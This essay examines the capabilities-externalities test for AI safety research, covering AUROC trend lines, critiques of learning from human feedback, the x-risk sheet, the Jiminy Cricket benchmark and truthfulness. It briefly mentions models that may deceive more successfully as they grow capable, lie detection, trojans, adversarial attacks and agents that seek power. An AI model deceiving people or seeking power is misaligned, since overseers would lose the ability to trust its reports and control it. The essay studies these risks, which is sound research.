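Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had tried to make a language model more reliable by training it on examples that people had devised to make it fail. In a discussion of Redwood, Dan H said he had seen no empirical demonstration that this line of research could have limited capabilities externalities, although defending models against some automated attacks did seem separable from making them more capable. He was replying to somebody who was about equally sceptical of all such claims. Dan H was unwilling to rely on common sense to settle the question. He wrote that deep learning is often unintelligible even in hindsight, and that he still didn't understand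 why the methods in some of his own papers worked.

The words "so far" matter in the transparency example because the second step detects only how a method affects the models it has been tried on, using the chosen measures, so it can't detect how others will later use the idea. For example, a discovery about how a network stores information might leave every score unchanged this year but help an engineer design a better network the next.

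The procedure also assumes that a researcher can apply the method being tested to one copy of a model, withhold it from another, and compare the two. A benchmark does not change a model by itself, so researchers cannot run the second step on a benchmark, at least not in the form that Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it.

### Anomaly detection as the worked example

Both the paper and the posts illustrate the test with anomaly detection. An anomaly detector gives each input a score for how unusual it looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms, so a detector's success rate depends on the threshold its operator chooses.

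Researchers avoid this problem with a measure called AUROC. They plot the share of anomalies caught against the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. This plot is called the *receiver operating characteristic* curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC is also the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. For example, suppose that two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4, and that three ordinary photographs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The detector ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.5, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

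Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted the AUROC of several ImageNet classifiers against their accuracy. The points follow a rising line, since classifiers that are better at recognising familiar objects also tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar ones. A method that only makes a classifier more accurate moves it along the line. They marked one such method on the plot and wrote that it "does not make the model safer than it would be by default". Another method raised a model well above the line with little change in accuracy, which showed that differential progress on this problem was possible.

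Hendrycks and Woodside then extended the line to the point where a classifier gets every ImageNet photograph right, and read off an AUROC of only about 88%. A detector at that level would still get about 12 pairs in every 100 wrong. Accuracy depends only on pictures of things within the classifier's categories, so a classifier could label all of those correctly and still label an unfamiliar object a dog with equal confidence. If the line holds, better classification alone will never close the last 12 points, and doing so will require methods that raise the line itself. But the figure is an extrapolation, and the trend might bend before accuracy reaches 100%. A different collection of anomalies would also probably give a different ceiling.

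The plot allows a researcher to split any method's gain into two parts. The numbers below are illustrative, except that the line ends at the 88% that Hendrycks and Woodside read off. Suppose the trend is

expected AUROC = 48 + 0.4 × accuracy

with both measured in per cent. The starting model has 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 76%, so it sits exactly on the line. A new method raises its accuracy to 75% and its AUROC to 84%, a total gain of 8 points. Five points of accuracy would normally bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 points of AUROC, however anybody obtained them. So the model has moved 2 points along the line and 6 points above it, and only those 6 are differential progress. The table compares this mixed method with two others.

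| Illustrative method | Accuracy | AUROC | Total gain | Along the line | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70% | 76% | – | – | – |
| Mixed method | 75% | 84% | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Pure capability method | 80% | 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Pure safety method | 70% | 80% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last two methods reach the same AUROC, so anyone who saw only the safety metric would think them equally good.

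Hendrycks and Mazeika also spoke of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they added "so to speak", and the ratio is best not taken literally. Dividing AUROC by accuracy gives about 1.09 for the starting model and 1.00 for the pure capability method, which would suggest that the balance got worse, even though the second model is exactly on the trend line. Distance from the line is a better guide. Like the relative robustness score of 2019, it subtracts what general ability would explain.

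### Improving the balance, or leaving capabilities alone

The test has a weak form and a strict form. A method passes the weak form if it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. It passes the strict form, which Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended to researchers who want to be "even more precautionary", only if it adds nothing, or almost nothing, to general capabilities.

The weak and strict forms of the test can give different results. The mixed method in the table easily passes the weak form but fails the strict one, because it adds five points of accuracy. The pure safety method passes both. But the mixed method brought 6 points of differential progress and the pure one brought 4, so a researcher who follows the strict form would reject the method that improved safety more relative to the trend. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm five points of accuracy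 do, which the plot doesn't show.

Hendrycks and Woodside thought researchers would seldom face this choice, because many areas had hardly any externalities. They said almost no paper on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks) had improved ordinary accuracy. Work on anomaly detection often looks for better signs of anomalous inputs in what a finished classifier already computes. Such work doesn't change the classifier or its accuracy, so it passes the strict form of the test.

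They thought there would be more reason to accept a gain in capability if safety work ever became impossible without one. They also didn't want researchers to make models less capable, since developers would be unlikely to adopt methods that did so. They admitted that even a pure safety gain could hasten dangerous AI a little, because companies are more willing to deploy a system they regard as safe, but they considered this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They thought anyone who took it too seriously would also have to stop talking about existential risk, since such talk draws attention and investment to AI.

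Hendrycks and Mazeika replied to several objections in their paper, including some researchers' claim that they must build more capable systems first because certain long-term safety problems can't be studied on weak ones. They replied that many important problems can be studied already, and that the rest of the field will supply the capabilities soon enough, since general capabilities research is not neglected. Their forecast about the field has held up well, but the argument depends on safety researchers having access to the stronger models that others build.

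Another objection comes from organisations that believe they have the purest motives and should therefore build powerful AI before anyone else does. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that any organisation could reliably keep a large lead. Even if one could, they thought that putting the resources into safety research might reduce risk more. Another worry is that safety work makes people complacent, so that they deploy systems too early. They treated this as a warning for the future, since many companies at the time had no safety research team.

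The test's proponents didn't want it to set researchers against each other. Their model was computer security, where specialists work alongside the engineers who write the software, and they advised against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing. Their hope was unlikely to be met, because the test's second step counts capability gains, the usual goal of their colleagues, against a method. Their position was consistent, though. Other people would go on advancing capabilities, and safety researchers would specialise in what those people were not doing.

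### Learning from human preferences

The most contentious technique to fail the test was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which many safety researchers considered a safety method. People compare pairs of a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. The hope is that the first model will learn what people mean, including things they would struggle to write down as rules.

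Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that "users prefer smarter models". Someone who picks the better of two summaries gives information about how to summarise well. Developers were collecting such choices for summarising, answering questions and writing code, and a model that learns from all of them gets better at all three. Companies already used human feedback to improve search engines, advertising, recommendations and machine translation, and calling the same sort of data "human values" doesn't change what a model learns from it. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that modelling people's preferences about tasks often fails the capabilities-externalities test.

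Their second complaint, unrelated to externalities, was that preferences can be inconsistent, badly thought out and tied to particular circumstances, so they may be a poor guide in the unfamiliar world that very capable AI would bring about.

As an alternative, they wanted systems to learn human values directly, meaning things that matter in many ethical theories: wellbeing, knowledge, friendship, keeping promises, not lying, and special obligations to particular people. A theory of ethics contains much less information about how to write a good summary than a million human ratings do, so a system that learns it should gain less general ability. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, and they warned that a researcher might try to teach it by building a better general predictor of results, which would be capabilities research again. They also divided truthfulness into parts, counting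 some as safety and one as capability.

Their case against preference learning is plausible, but it rests on the kind of information in the data rather than on the before-and-after scores that the second step calls for. It also follows partly from the definition. The list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and executing clear instructions, so a technique meant to improve them could hardly pass. If training on preferences mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, a list limited to knowledge and reasoning might have produced a milder verdict. Supporters also had a reason for working on the technique that the test doesn't cover, which is that several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same methods.

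### The argument under the Altman interview

In January 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that people talk about capabilities and alignment as if they were unrelated, with bad researchers pursuing one and good researchers the other. "They're almost the same thing," he said. He said progress on capabilities had let OpenAI make its systems safer, and vice versa. A forum post, *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, reproduced the remark. In the comments, a critic of the test who had done early work on learning from human feedback argued with a defender about whether safety researchers should avoid externalities.

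The critic didn't agree with Altman either. The relevant question, on this view, is how safe AI systems are at the point when they reach a given level of capability. Reaching that level sooner is no help, because the weaker systems that came before were never going to kill everyone. So far, this is close to the reasoning behind the trend line. But the critic thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, since researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. One unit of safety with no capabilities attached seemed worse than ten units of safety with one of capabilities. The critic proposed judging work by something like this sum:

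value = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the rate at which safety is traded against time. The first option is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better if X is below 9. This calculation has the same form as s − c, the change in the margin of safety, but it includes a weight because the two quantities are no longer both in years. Applying the strict form of the test amounts to assuming that X is very large. The critic complained that nobody in the safety community had offered reasonable-looking estimates to support that assumption.

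The critic did offer estimates, and called them rough. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and none of them cared about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of people working directly on capabilities would add only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much of the progress comes from computing power. At a pace 1% faster, ten years of progress would take about 9.9 years, a loss of about five weeks. In exchange, a tenth of the field could choose its safety projects freely for a decade.

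Earlier in the exchange, the defender had raised a contrary case. OpenAI's alignment team had built InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, and the defender said this work was "instrumental" in making ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it would have otherwise. ChatGPT then made Google more competitive in AI and drew many billions of dollars into the race. If that is right, an average over all safety researchers is misleading, because one project can account for most of the harm. The critic blamed the launch instead, because OpenAI had offered ChatGPT free to the public, whereas Anthropic had trained an extremely similar system earlier and used it for research without attracting attention. The critic argued that people who worry about races should object to the hype a company generates, not to the research that makes its products work.

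Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI needed the technique as well as the launch, but they lead to different advice. A researcher can decide not to develop a technique but usually has no say in how an employer releases it, which supports the defender. However, Anthropic's similar system suggests that others would soon have had the technique anyway.

The defender and the critic disagreed less about the goal than they seemed to. The defender had already said that the underlying goal is to improve the safety-capabilities ratio, and denied only that researchers should use that ratio to make decisions. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which people follow when they choose. Someone may believe that a lie is right whenever it does more good than harm and still resolve never to lie, because people easily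 talk themselves into lying. The defender thought that safety researchers were in a similar position because they are uncertain about the effects of their work, have large incentives to make models more capable, compete with one another, and are prone to motivated reasoning. A simple rule of adding as little capability as possible is harder to manipulate than a forecast that some capability gain will help safety later. This is a better argument for the strict form of the test than any in the paper, but it gets weaker as the rule excludes more useful work, and the critic thought the rule excluded a great deal.

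How much the test excludes depends on what counts as a capabilities externality. If making AI products more valuable counts, hardly any useful safety work would pass. The critic pointed out that unreliable systems are a major obstacle to many uses of machine learning, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice will make AI products more valuable. Honesty research has the same effect, because companies hesitate to deploy a system that confidently states falsehoods. Research on the inner workings of models often has effects "far from zero".

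The defender replied that general capability and commercial value are different things. A more honest or more transparent model may sell better without being more intelligent. Researchers can also measure general capability, which the defender considered a dominant factor in AI development. In computer vision, the main measure was ImageNet accuracy, because it correlates closely with performance on many other tasks. Methods that protect a classifier against attack lower its ImageNet accuracy, so they pass the test regardless of their effect on sales. The defender couldn't name one leading model that owed its gain in accuracy to transparency research. Another commenter expected that to change as such research inspired better network designs.

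The distinction is sound for robustness but much weaker for chatbots. In the same exchange, the defender repeated the long list of general capabilities, which includes helpfulness, informativeness and efficiency. These are very nearly what customers pay for. So the critic had a point in saying that people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, although the defender had a clearer idea in mind when discussing image classifiers.

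They agreed more about deliberate capabilities work. The critic was sympathetic to the view that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models sooner just to study their problems. The externality is larger in that case because the researchers are aiming at capability, and most of the easy discoveries can still be made when bigger models arrive anyway. The critic also thought that safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which some of them had done on purpose. Clever ideas from safety researchers had mattered much less, because the field advances largely by spending more money on larger models.

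The defender did not regard any research area as permanently safe. In their view, if work on adversarial robustness proved to be the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would move into it in large numbers, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

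## The first benchmarks judged by the test, 2022

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote their test for methods, but their other statements in 2022 imply that it also applies to benchmarks. They believed that concrete goals and metrics drive nearly all progress in machine learning. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that until a problem has a metric, researchers find it hard to make progress or even to tell whether they have made any. Once it has one, effort moves towards whatever the metric emphasises. They recommended designing metrics as a way for a single researcher to have unusually large influence.

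Hendrycks and Mazeika also warned that trying to raise a safety metric can end up raising general capabilities, as the builder of model C does. If a new metric attracts a hundred teams, and eighty of them find that the easiest way to score better is to build a better general-purpose model, the designer's choice of metric has led to eighty externalities. Choosing a metric that general ability doesn't improve might have avoided them all, so it makes sense to judge the metric before judging the methods people develop for it.

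### Two scoring rules for the same predictions

Hendrycks and Woodside judged a metric in this way in the fifth post of their series, a survey of safety research areas. The area was calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence is accurate, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. One possible measure is the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − y)²

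over all the model's predictions. Here p is the probability the model gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Two perfectly calibrated weather forecasters can get different Brier scores. In a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning. The other forecasts 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.09, only because the second knows more about the weather. Expected calibration error, which groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and results, is zero for both.

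Hendrycks and Woodside therefore advised safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main summary of calibration, because it follows accuracy much more closely than purer calibration measures do. They thought most of the field already distinguished calibration from accuracy. Even with the same questions, models and predictions, the choice of scoring rule determines whether a leaderboard rewards capability research. However, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning can have low calibration error and still be useless, so anyone who ranks systems by calibration error alone should also publish their accuracy.

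### The x-risk sheet

Researchers can't run the test's before-and-after comparison on a benchmark, but its authors can answer questions about it. Hendrycks and Mazeika provided a 15-item form for this, the x-risk sheet. In items 1 to 8, authors explain how their work might make advanced AI safer and consider, for example, whether the results are fragile or whether competition would push companies to drop the approach. Items 9 to 14 cover the safety-capabilities balance, and item 15 is for clarifications.

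| Item | Form of answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Overview | Written | How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities? |
| 10. Red teaming | Written | How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? |
| 11. General tasks | Box | Does it advance tasks that people already regard as ordinary capabilities research? |
| 12. General goals | Box | Does it improve, or help research towards, anything on the long list of general capabilities? |
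| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Box | Do general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predict the skill in people? |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Box | Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities? |

A tick in any of the four boxes is evidence against the work, but Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote at the top of the form that no single answer is decisive. They thought the simplest way to answer item 9 was to argue that the work improves safety and has no appreciable capabilities externalities. They included item 10 to make authors argue against their own position, and encouraged them to anticipate objections and say what would change their minds.

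The form is less demanding than the two measurements, since an author can complete it without running an experiment, but it fits benchmarks better. Item 12 covers work even if it only helps other people's research towards a general capability, and benchmarks have most of their effect this way. Item 13 concerns the skill itself, so it applies whether the paper offers a way to improve that skill or only to measure it.

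Item 13 uses people for comparison because they are the general intelligences we already have. Hendrycks and Mazeika defined general cognitive ability as the ability to solve arbitrary abstract problems that need no expertise. If people who are good at such problems are also good at a particular skill, a machine that acquires that skill may be acquiring general intelligence. This inference is sometimes wrong. Mental arithmetic probably correlates with general ability in people, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic and nothing else.

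Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for five existing papers. Three introduced methods: one for training image classifiers to withstand attack, one for detecting anomalies, and one for finding trojans. The fourth showed mathematically that optimal agents tend to seek power, and the fifth introduced a benchmark. All five were judged favorably, so readers had no example of a paper that failed.

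The training method for the attack-resistant classifiers lowers ordinary accuracy and raises costs, so it has no capabilities externality of its own. The same drawbacks led Hendrycks and Mazeika to tick item 8 on its sheet, which covers competitive pressures, and they admitted that most real-world image classifiers don't use the method. Under item 10, they also noted that other researchers had used this kind of training to improve language models, a side effect that no measurement on the original classifiers would have detected.

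### Jiminy Cricket

Jiminy Cricket, named after the insect that acts as Pinocchio's conscience, was the only benchmark among the five examples. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built it from 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "go west", and earns points by solving puzzles.

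The points have little to do with right and wrong. In the circus game *Ballyhoo*, a player who tries to steal a blind guard's glasses fails but loses no points. The team found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points when experts played the games were immoral. They worried that developers would soon train general-purpose agents on large collections of games, and that the agents would learn bad habits from them.

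To measure this, students learned the games' programming language, spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code, and added 3,712 moral labels. Each label records whether an action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. A failed attempt scores one point less than the completed act, but never below 1. The students labelled an action bad if it had a bad aspect, even if circumstances might have justified it. When two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they always agreed on the broad category and agreed on the seriousness score 95% of the time.

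An agent's *immorality* score is the sum of the degrees of all the harm it does to others in one session. Its progress is the share of the remaining points that it wins:

completion = 100 × (final score − starting score) / (maximum score − starting score)

An agent that starts with 20 points out of 100 and finishes with 24 has completed 5% of the 80 points that remained. Agents tend to get stuck early in these games, so the team started them at five different places along an expert's route through each game. This more than tripled the number of different labelled scenarios an agent met.

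The team intended the labels only for scoring. Anyone who wanted a better-behaved agent was supposed to get the moral knowledge from somewhere else. Their own attempt began with CALM, the best existing agent that could play without a ready-made list of valid commands. It uses the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and then chooses among them with a learned estimate, Q, of the points each will lead to. Hendrycks and colleagues added an "artificial conscience", which is a second language model that they had trained on the commonsense morality questions in ETHICS. It reads each suggested command as a sentence and rates how immoral it sounds. If the rating is above a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the estimate:

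Q′ = Q − 10 × [1 if the rating is above the threshold, otherwise 0]

Suppose hitting a troll has an estimate of 4 and walking north has an estimate of 3. If the conscience flags hitting the troll as wrong, the estimate for hitting it drops to −6, and the agent almost certainly walks north.

| Player | Immorality | Completion | Immorality per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's suggestions | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
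| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with the conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
| CALM with the true moral labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The conscience cut immorality by 39% and hardly affected completion. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but that is roughly how much higher CALM's score was than the new agent's.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games. The new agent also behaved better throughout training, so it didn't need to commit immoral acts such as murder to learn to avoid them. Deducting points for actions that the conscience flagged as immoral worked less well, with an immorality score of 2.15.

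An agent can also appear moral by doing very little. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for this by comparing the two agents after every possible number of moves, and the conscience reduced immorality by more than stopping CALM early would have. As a method, the conscience is therefore close to model B, because it improved the safety metric and left the capability metric about the same.

This is good evidence about agents that complete less than 4% of a game, but much weaker evidence about stronger ones. According to the paper, the expert routes contain few unnecessary wrongs, yet their average immorality score is 14.12, so finishing these games apparently requires some bad behaviour. A capable agent would have to choose between winning and behaving well far more often than CALM did. The same conflict matters in MACHIAVELLI, a later benchmark made from text games.

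The last column of the results, immorality per point of completion, can reward better play alone. The team had a fair reason for introducing it, since agents that get further may be forced into more wrongdoing. But CALM behaved slightly worse than the random player, and its immorality per point was still 73% lower because it played better. Developers who competed on that number could win by building better players without making them behave any better. If they competed on total immorality, better play wouldn't help them in this way, although building an agent that does nothing would. The same benchmark can therefore pass or fail the test depending on which of its scores goes on the leaderboard.

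### The sheet for Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and Mazeika were joint first authors of the Jiminy Cricket paper, so they were judging their own work when they filled in its x-risk sheet the following year. In item 1, they argued that the benchmark reduces the risk of *proxy misspecification*, which means giving an AI system a measurable goal that fails to capture what people value. They added that it shows researchers can improve safety metrics without improving capability metrics. They conceded that the games offer few chances to seek power and have no obvious connection to existential risk, but considered basic decency a necessary first step.

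They next answered that an artificial conscience would work rather like an interlock, a device that prevents a machine from operating dangerously, though malicious users could remove it. The benchmark would also help indirectly, by making a safety problem concrete and supporting standards and a safety culture. To illustrate the stakes, they imagined an AI system that controls critical infrastructure and causes enormous harm because it lacks information about what people value.

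They ticked item 6, which concerns whether AI could ever do much better than people at the task. People had labelled every scenario, so people can already avoid these harms. They left item 7, on human unreliability, blank. People wrote the labels and the training data, but the agent doesn't depend on people while it plays.

Under item 9, on the safety-capabilities balance, they argued that the release added a "safety dimension" to environments people were already using, without adding a significant number of new environments for capability research. Jiminy Cricket's games overlap with those in Jericho, an existing collection that researchers used to develop agents that play text games.

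That is the right kind of argument for a benchmark, because it compares what developers had before the release with what they had afterwards. But Hendrycks and colleagues advertised previously unavailable games in the 2021 paper, which suggests that developers gained more than the argument implies. Five of the 25 games, including *Deadline* and *Moonmist*, had never awarded points, so agents that learn from rewards couldn't train on them until the team wrote a scoring system for each. The team also released expert walkthroughs and a complete, machine-readable account of the objects in every game. None of this probably sped up AI much, since text adventures are a small field and the agents were bad at them, but the sheet should have mentioned the five games that were new to reinforcement learning.

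Under item 10, they did admit one externality, in the supporting software. Most of the running time in their experiments went to generating command suggestions with GPT-2. The standard library for running such models, made by the company Hugging Face, copied the scene description for every suggestion and processed each copy separately. The team rewrote the code to process the description once and reuse the result. In a test on the game *Zork I*, running time fell from 5.04 to 3.95 hours and peak memory from 9.06 to 2.52 gigabytes. These figures also reflect some changes to the agent that the sheet does not list. Those changes raised the agent's score from 28.55 to 31.31.

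Faster sampling helps anyone who wants many outputs from one prompt. Item 12 lists efficiency among the general capabilities, but Hendrycks and Mazeika left that box blank. They explained that the code was a minor part of the work and that other tools already offered similar speedups, so its marginal effect was low.

They were probably right about the code. But the argument is too easy as a general defence, because almost anyone who makes a modest improvement can say that somebody else would have made it. The thousands of safety researchers whom Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to recruit could all leave item 12 blank on the same grounds. Self-assessment has an obvious weakness, but it also has an advantage here, because an outside reviewer might never have noticed the sampling code, which the paper describes mainly in an appendix.

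More importantly, a developer could raise their score on Jiminy Cricket by waiting for a better language model and using it as the conscience. Replacing the conscience's judgements with the true moral labels cut immorality to 0.13, so most of the wrongdoing that remained with the conscience in place came from its mistakes. Its underlying model got only 63.4% on the harder commonsense questions in ETHICS, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected stronger models of morality to improve the agent's behaviour. Scores on ETHICS had already risen as language models improved in general. Item 14 is the natural place to discuss this reliance on general progress, but the clarifications under item 15 cover only items 6, 7, 10 and 12.

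### Truthfulness in three parts

The side effects of working on a safety problem also depend on how researchers define it, and truthfulness is an example. Hendrycks and Woodside divided it into three goals:

- **Accuracy:** the model has correct beliefs about the world.
- **Calibration:** it reports its beliefs with appropriate confidence.
- **Honesty:** it reports what it actually believes.

They counted calibration and honesty as safety goals. They counted accuracy as a capability, because a model that pursued the truth as hard as possible would be a general research assistant, and people would probably use it to advance AI. They saw little evidence that honesty improves as models become more capable, and thought it might get worse, because a more capable model can deceive more successfully.

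TruthfulQA mixes all three. Suppose a model answers that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. It may have learned the superstition as fact, which is a failure of accuracy. It may have some internal representation of the truth but repeat the superstition anyway, which is a failure of honesty in the sense above. Or it may be unsure and state its best guess too firmly. The judges see only the answer and mark it false in each case.

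The invented figures below show how two kinds of work could have the same effect on a model's score out of 100 questions. They leave out calibration for simplicity.

| Illustrative model | Believes the misconception | Knows better but repeats it | Answers truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| After work on accuracy | 5 | 30 | 65 |
| After work on honesty | 20 | 15 | 65 |

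The last two rows show the same difference as models C and B. The two teams would tie on a TruthfulQA leaderboard, even though one taught the model more about the world and the other made it report more of what it already knew.

In the 2021 results, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA but better on the matching trivia, so a general lack of knowledge was probably not the main problem. The results can't establish whether the models had learned the misconceptions as facts or were repeating claims they represented as false. Under the three-part division, TruthfulQA is partly a safety benchmark, to an extent that depends on which kinds of failure are common in the models being tested.

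A purer honesty benchmark would need to establish what a model believes before checking what it says. In 2022 this was barely possible. Researchers had begun to find clusters of true and false statements in models' internal representations, but Hendrycks and Woodside listed criticisms including that the tools were very fragile and that experimenters goaded models into lying in contrived situations. They also saw a possible externality, since a good lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't normally use, and so help developers get better performance from it. They suggested studying a model's concept of truth rather than querying its knowledge.

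### Morality, anomalies and forecasts

Several other areas in the survey relate to datasets. Hendrycks and Woodside answered the two questions at the top of the table for each one.

| Area | Does general progress help? | Does the work add to general capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral decision-making | Yes | Avoidable, if researchers don't model preferences about tasks |
| Anomaly detection | Somewhat, though some common techniques do harm | Very little, especially if the underlying model stays fixed |
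| Resisting attacks | Barely | Almost never for images, but hand-written text examples seem to |
| Forecasting | Better retrieval of information might | Uncertain, and a reason to stop if it does |
| Cooperation | Perhaps, through longer-term planning | Yes, if researchers simply make agents better at games |

A model's score on ETHICS, a benchmark for moral decision-making, can rise in two ways. A better general model will tend to score higher because it understands the world better, including how morality applies to it. Training a fixed model on ideas such as wellbeing and impartiality can also raise its score, and may add almost nothing to its general ability. Hendrycks and Woodside judged moral decision-making by this second kind of work, but a public leaderboard gives equal credit for both. Developers were going to build better general models anyway, so ETHICS may cause little capabilities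 research, but it may still reward a great deal of it with higher scores.

Anomaly detection suggests how a benchmark's designer can address this, because most researchers in that area already leave the classifier unchanged. If the organiser of a leaderboard supplied one classifier and let entrants change only how they extract a warning signal from it, nobody could win by building a better classifier. If entrants could bring any classifier they liked, many would win that way, even with the same photographs.

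In another of the five x-risk sheets, on an anomaly detection method they had developed with Thomas Dietterich, Hendrycks and Mazeika worried that the work might make active learning more efficient in the longer term. In active learning, a model picks the examples that would be most useful for people to label, and better measures of which examples are unfamiliar to the model could improve its choices. They left item 12 blank because anomaly detection and active learning had so far borrowed little from each other.

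According to the entry on resisting attacks, automated attacks on text models did little to improve general capabilities, but examples that people wrote to fool a model seemed to improve them. This is plausible, since people trying to confuse a language model often write questions that require better understanding. Two datasets with the same safety purpose can therefore have different side effects, depending on how they were made.

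Cooperation benchmarks have a similar problem if they score agents by the number of points they win together, because developers can raise that score with better planning. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred to give agents a disposition to cooperate, such as a willingness to help strangers. A benchmark for this disposition would have to distinguish an agent that won't help from one that tries and fails.

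Forecasting was the hardest case, and the survey called the area tentative. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted AI to help political leaders make better decisions in crises, and they were already developing benchmarks of geopolitical events. But prediction comes first on their list of general capabilities. They also noted the objection that prediction is the essence of intelligence, which would make externalities hard to avoid. They replied that forecasting skill and IQ are not strongly related in people, and that even clever people find it hard to become exceptional forecasters.

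On the x-risk sheet, a forecasting benchmark would probably get a tick for item 12 and none for item 13, and the form provides no way to weigh one against the other. Hendrycks and Woodside said people should watch what happened and discourage the work if it appeared to contribute to general capabilities, as with any new area of safety research. This is sensible for a research programme, which funders can stop supporting, but less useful for a popular benchmark, which its designers can't recall once other groups have copies.

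### MMLU and MATH on the same form

The x-risk sheet didn't exist when Hendrycks and his colleagues released MMLU in 2020 and MATH in 2021, and neither benchmark is among the five worked examples from 2022. The answers below are therefore an exercise, and Hendrycks and Mazeika might have answered differently.

| Item | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 11. General tasks | Tick: answering questions was already a standard capability task | Tick: so was solving mathematical problems |
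| 12. General goals | Tick: it helps research towards reasoning and informativeness | Tick: it helps research towards reasoning |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Tick: many questions come from practice material for exams | Tick: the problems come from mathematics competitions |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Tick: its safety case depends on models knowing more | Doubtful |

Items 11 and 12 are easy to answer. Both benchmarks were designed to measure general abilities that models lacked and to get other researchers to improve those abilities. Neither was presented otherwise, so ticking these items doesn't reveal a hidden side effect.

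Item 13 is nearly as clear for MMLU. People take professional exams in law or medicine after years of education, and educational attainment is one of the two predictors in the question. For MATH, the relevant predictor is more likely the ability to solve abstract problems. Practice matters too, and a clever adult who has forgotten school algebra would do badly, but aptitude can predict a skill well even when the skill also depends on other things.

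Item 14, which covers whether work advances safety by way of capabilities, has the oddest answer. The safety argument for MMLU is that models become safer as they learn more about law and morality, so the box needs a tick. The only safety argument for MATH is a brief suggestion that step-by-step solutions might make answers easier to interpret. An author who took that seriously would tick the box too, but one who regarded it as an aside could leave the box blank, since work that doesn't advance safety at all can't advance it through capabilities. A blank box normally counts in a paper's favour, but here it would mean only that the paper hardly claimed any safety benefit.

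On a simple count of ticks, TruthfulQA would look rather like MATH, even though Lin and colleagues did design it to measure a safety property. It would probably get a tick for item 11, since it tests question-answering, and for item 12, since that item lists informativeness and Lin and colleagues scored answers for it. Education presumably helps people reject popular misconceptions, so item 13 may need a tick too. Only item 14 clearly favoured TruthfulQA in 2021, when larger models were doing worse.

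Counting ticks is therefore a poor way to compare benchmarks, and Hendrycks and Mazeika never proposed it. The boxes also don't record what is released with the test questions. MATH was released with a large training collection, while MMLU was mainly a set of test questions, yet items 11 to 13 give the two benchmarks the same ticks. The MATH paper would have had to mention the training data in a written answer to item 10, as Hendrycks and Mazeika did with their sampling code.

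## How prize organisers and grant-makers applied the test to benchmarks, 2022–2025

Applicants for a prize or grant have to satisfy a funder who can reject them, whereas an author who fills in an x-risk sheet judges their own work and loses nothing by giving a bad answer. Between 2022 and 2025, the organisers of four funding programmes had to decide how to treat work that might advance both safety and capabilities. Three of the programmes were for benchmarks and one was for safety research in general. The largest programme was expressly intended to measure capabilities.

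### The prizes of 2022

In October 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, offered prizes of $50,000 to $100,000 for ideas for safety benchmarks. It promised at least $100,000 in total, and up to $500,000 if the entries were good enough. Entrants needed only a short write-up that made the case for the benchmark and explained how to build it, not a dataset or code. The judges were Hendrycks; Collin Burns, who had co-written the ETHICS, MMLU and MATH papers; and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center.

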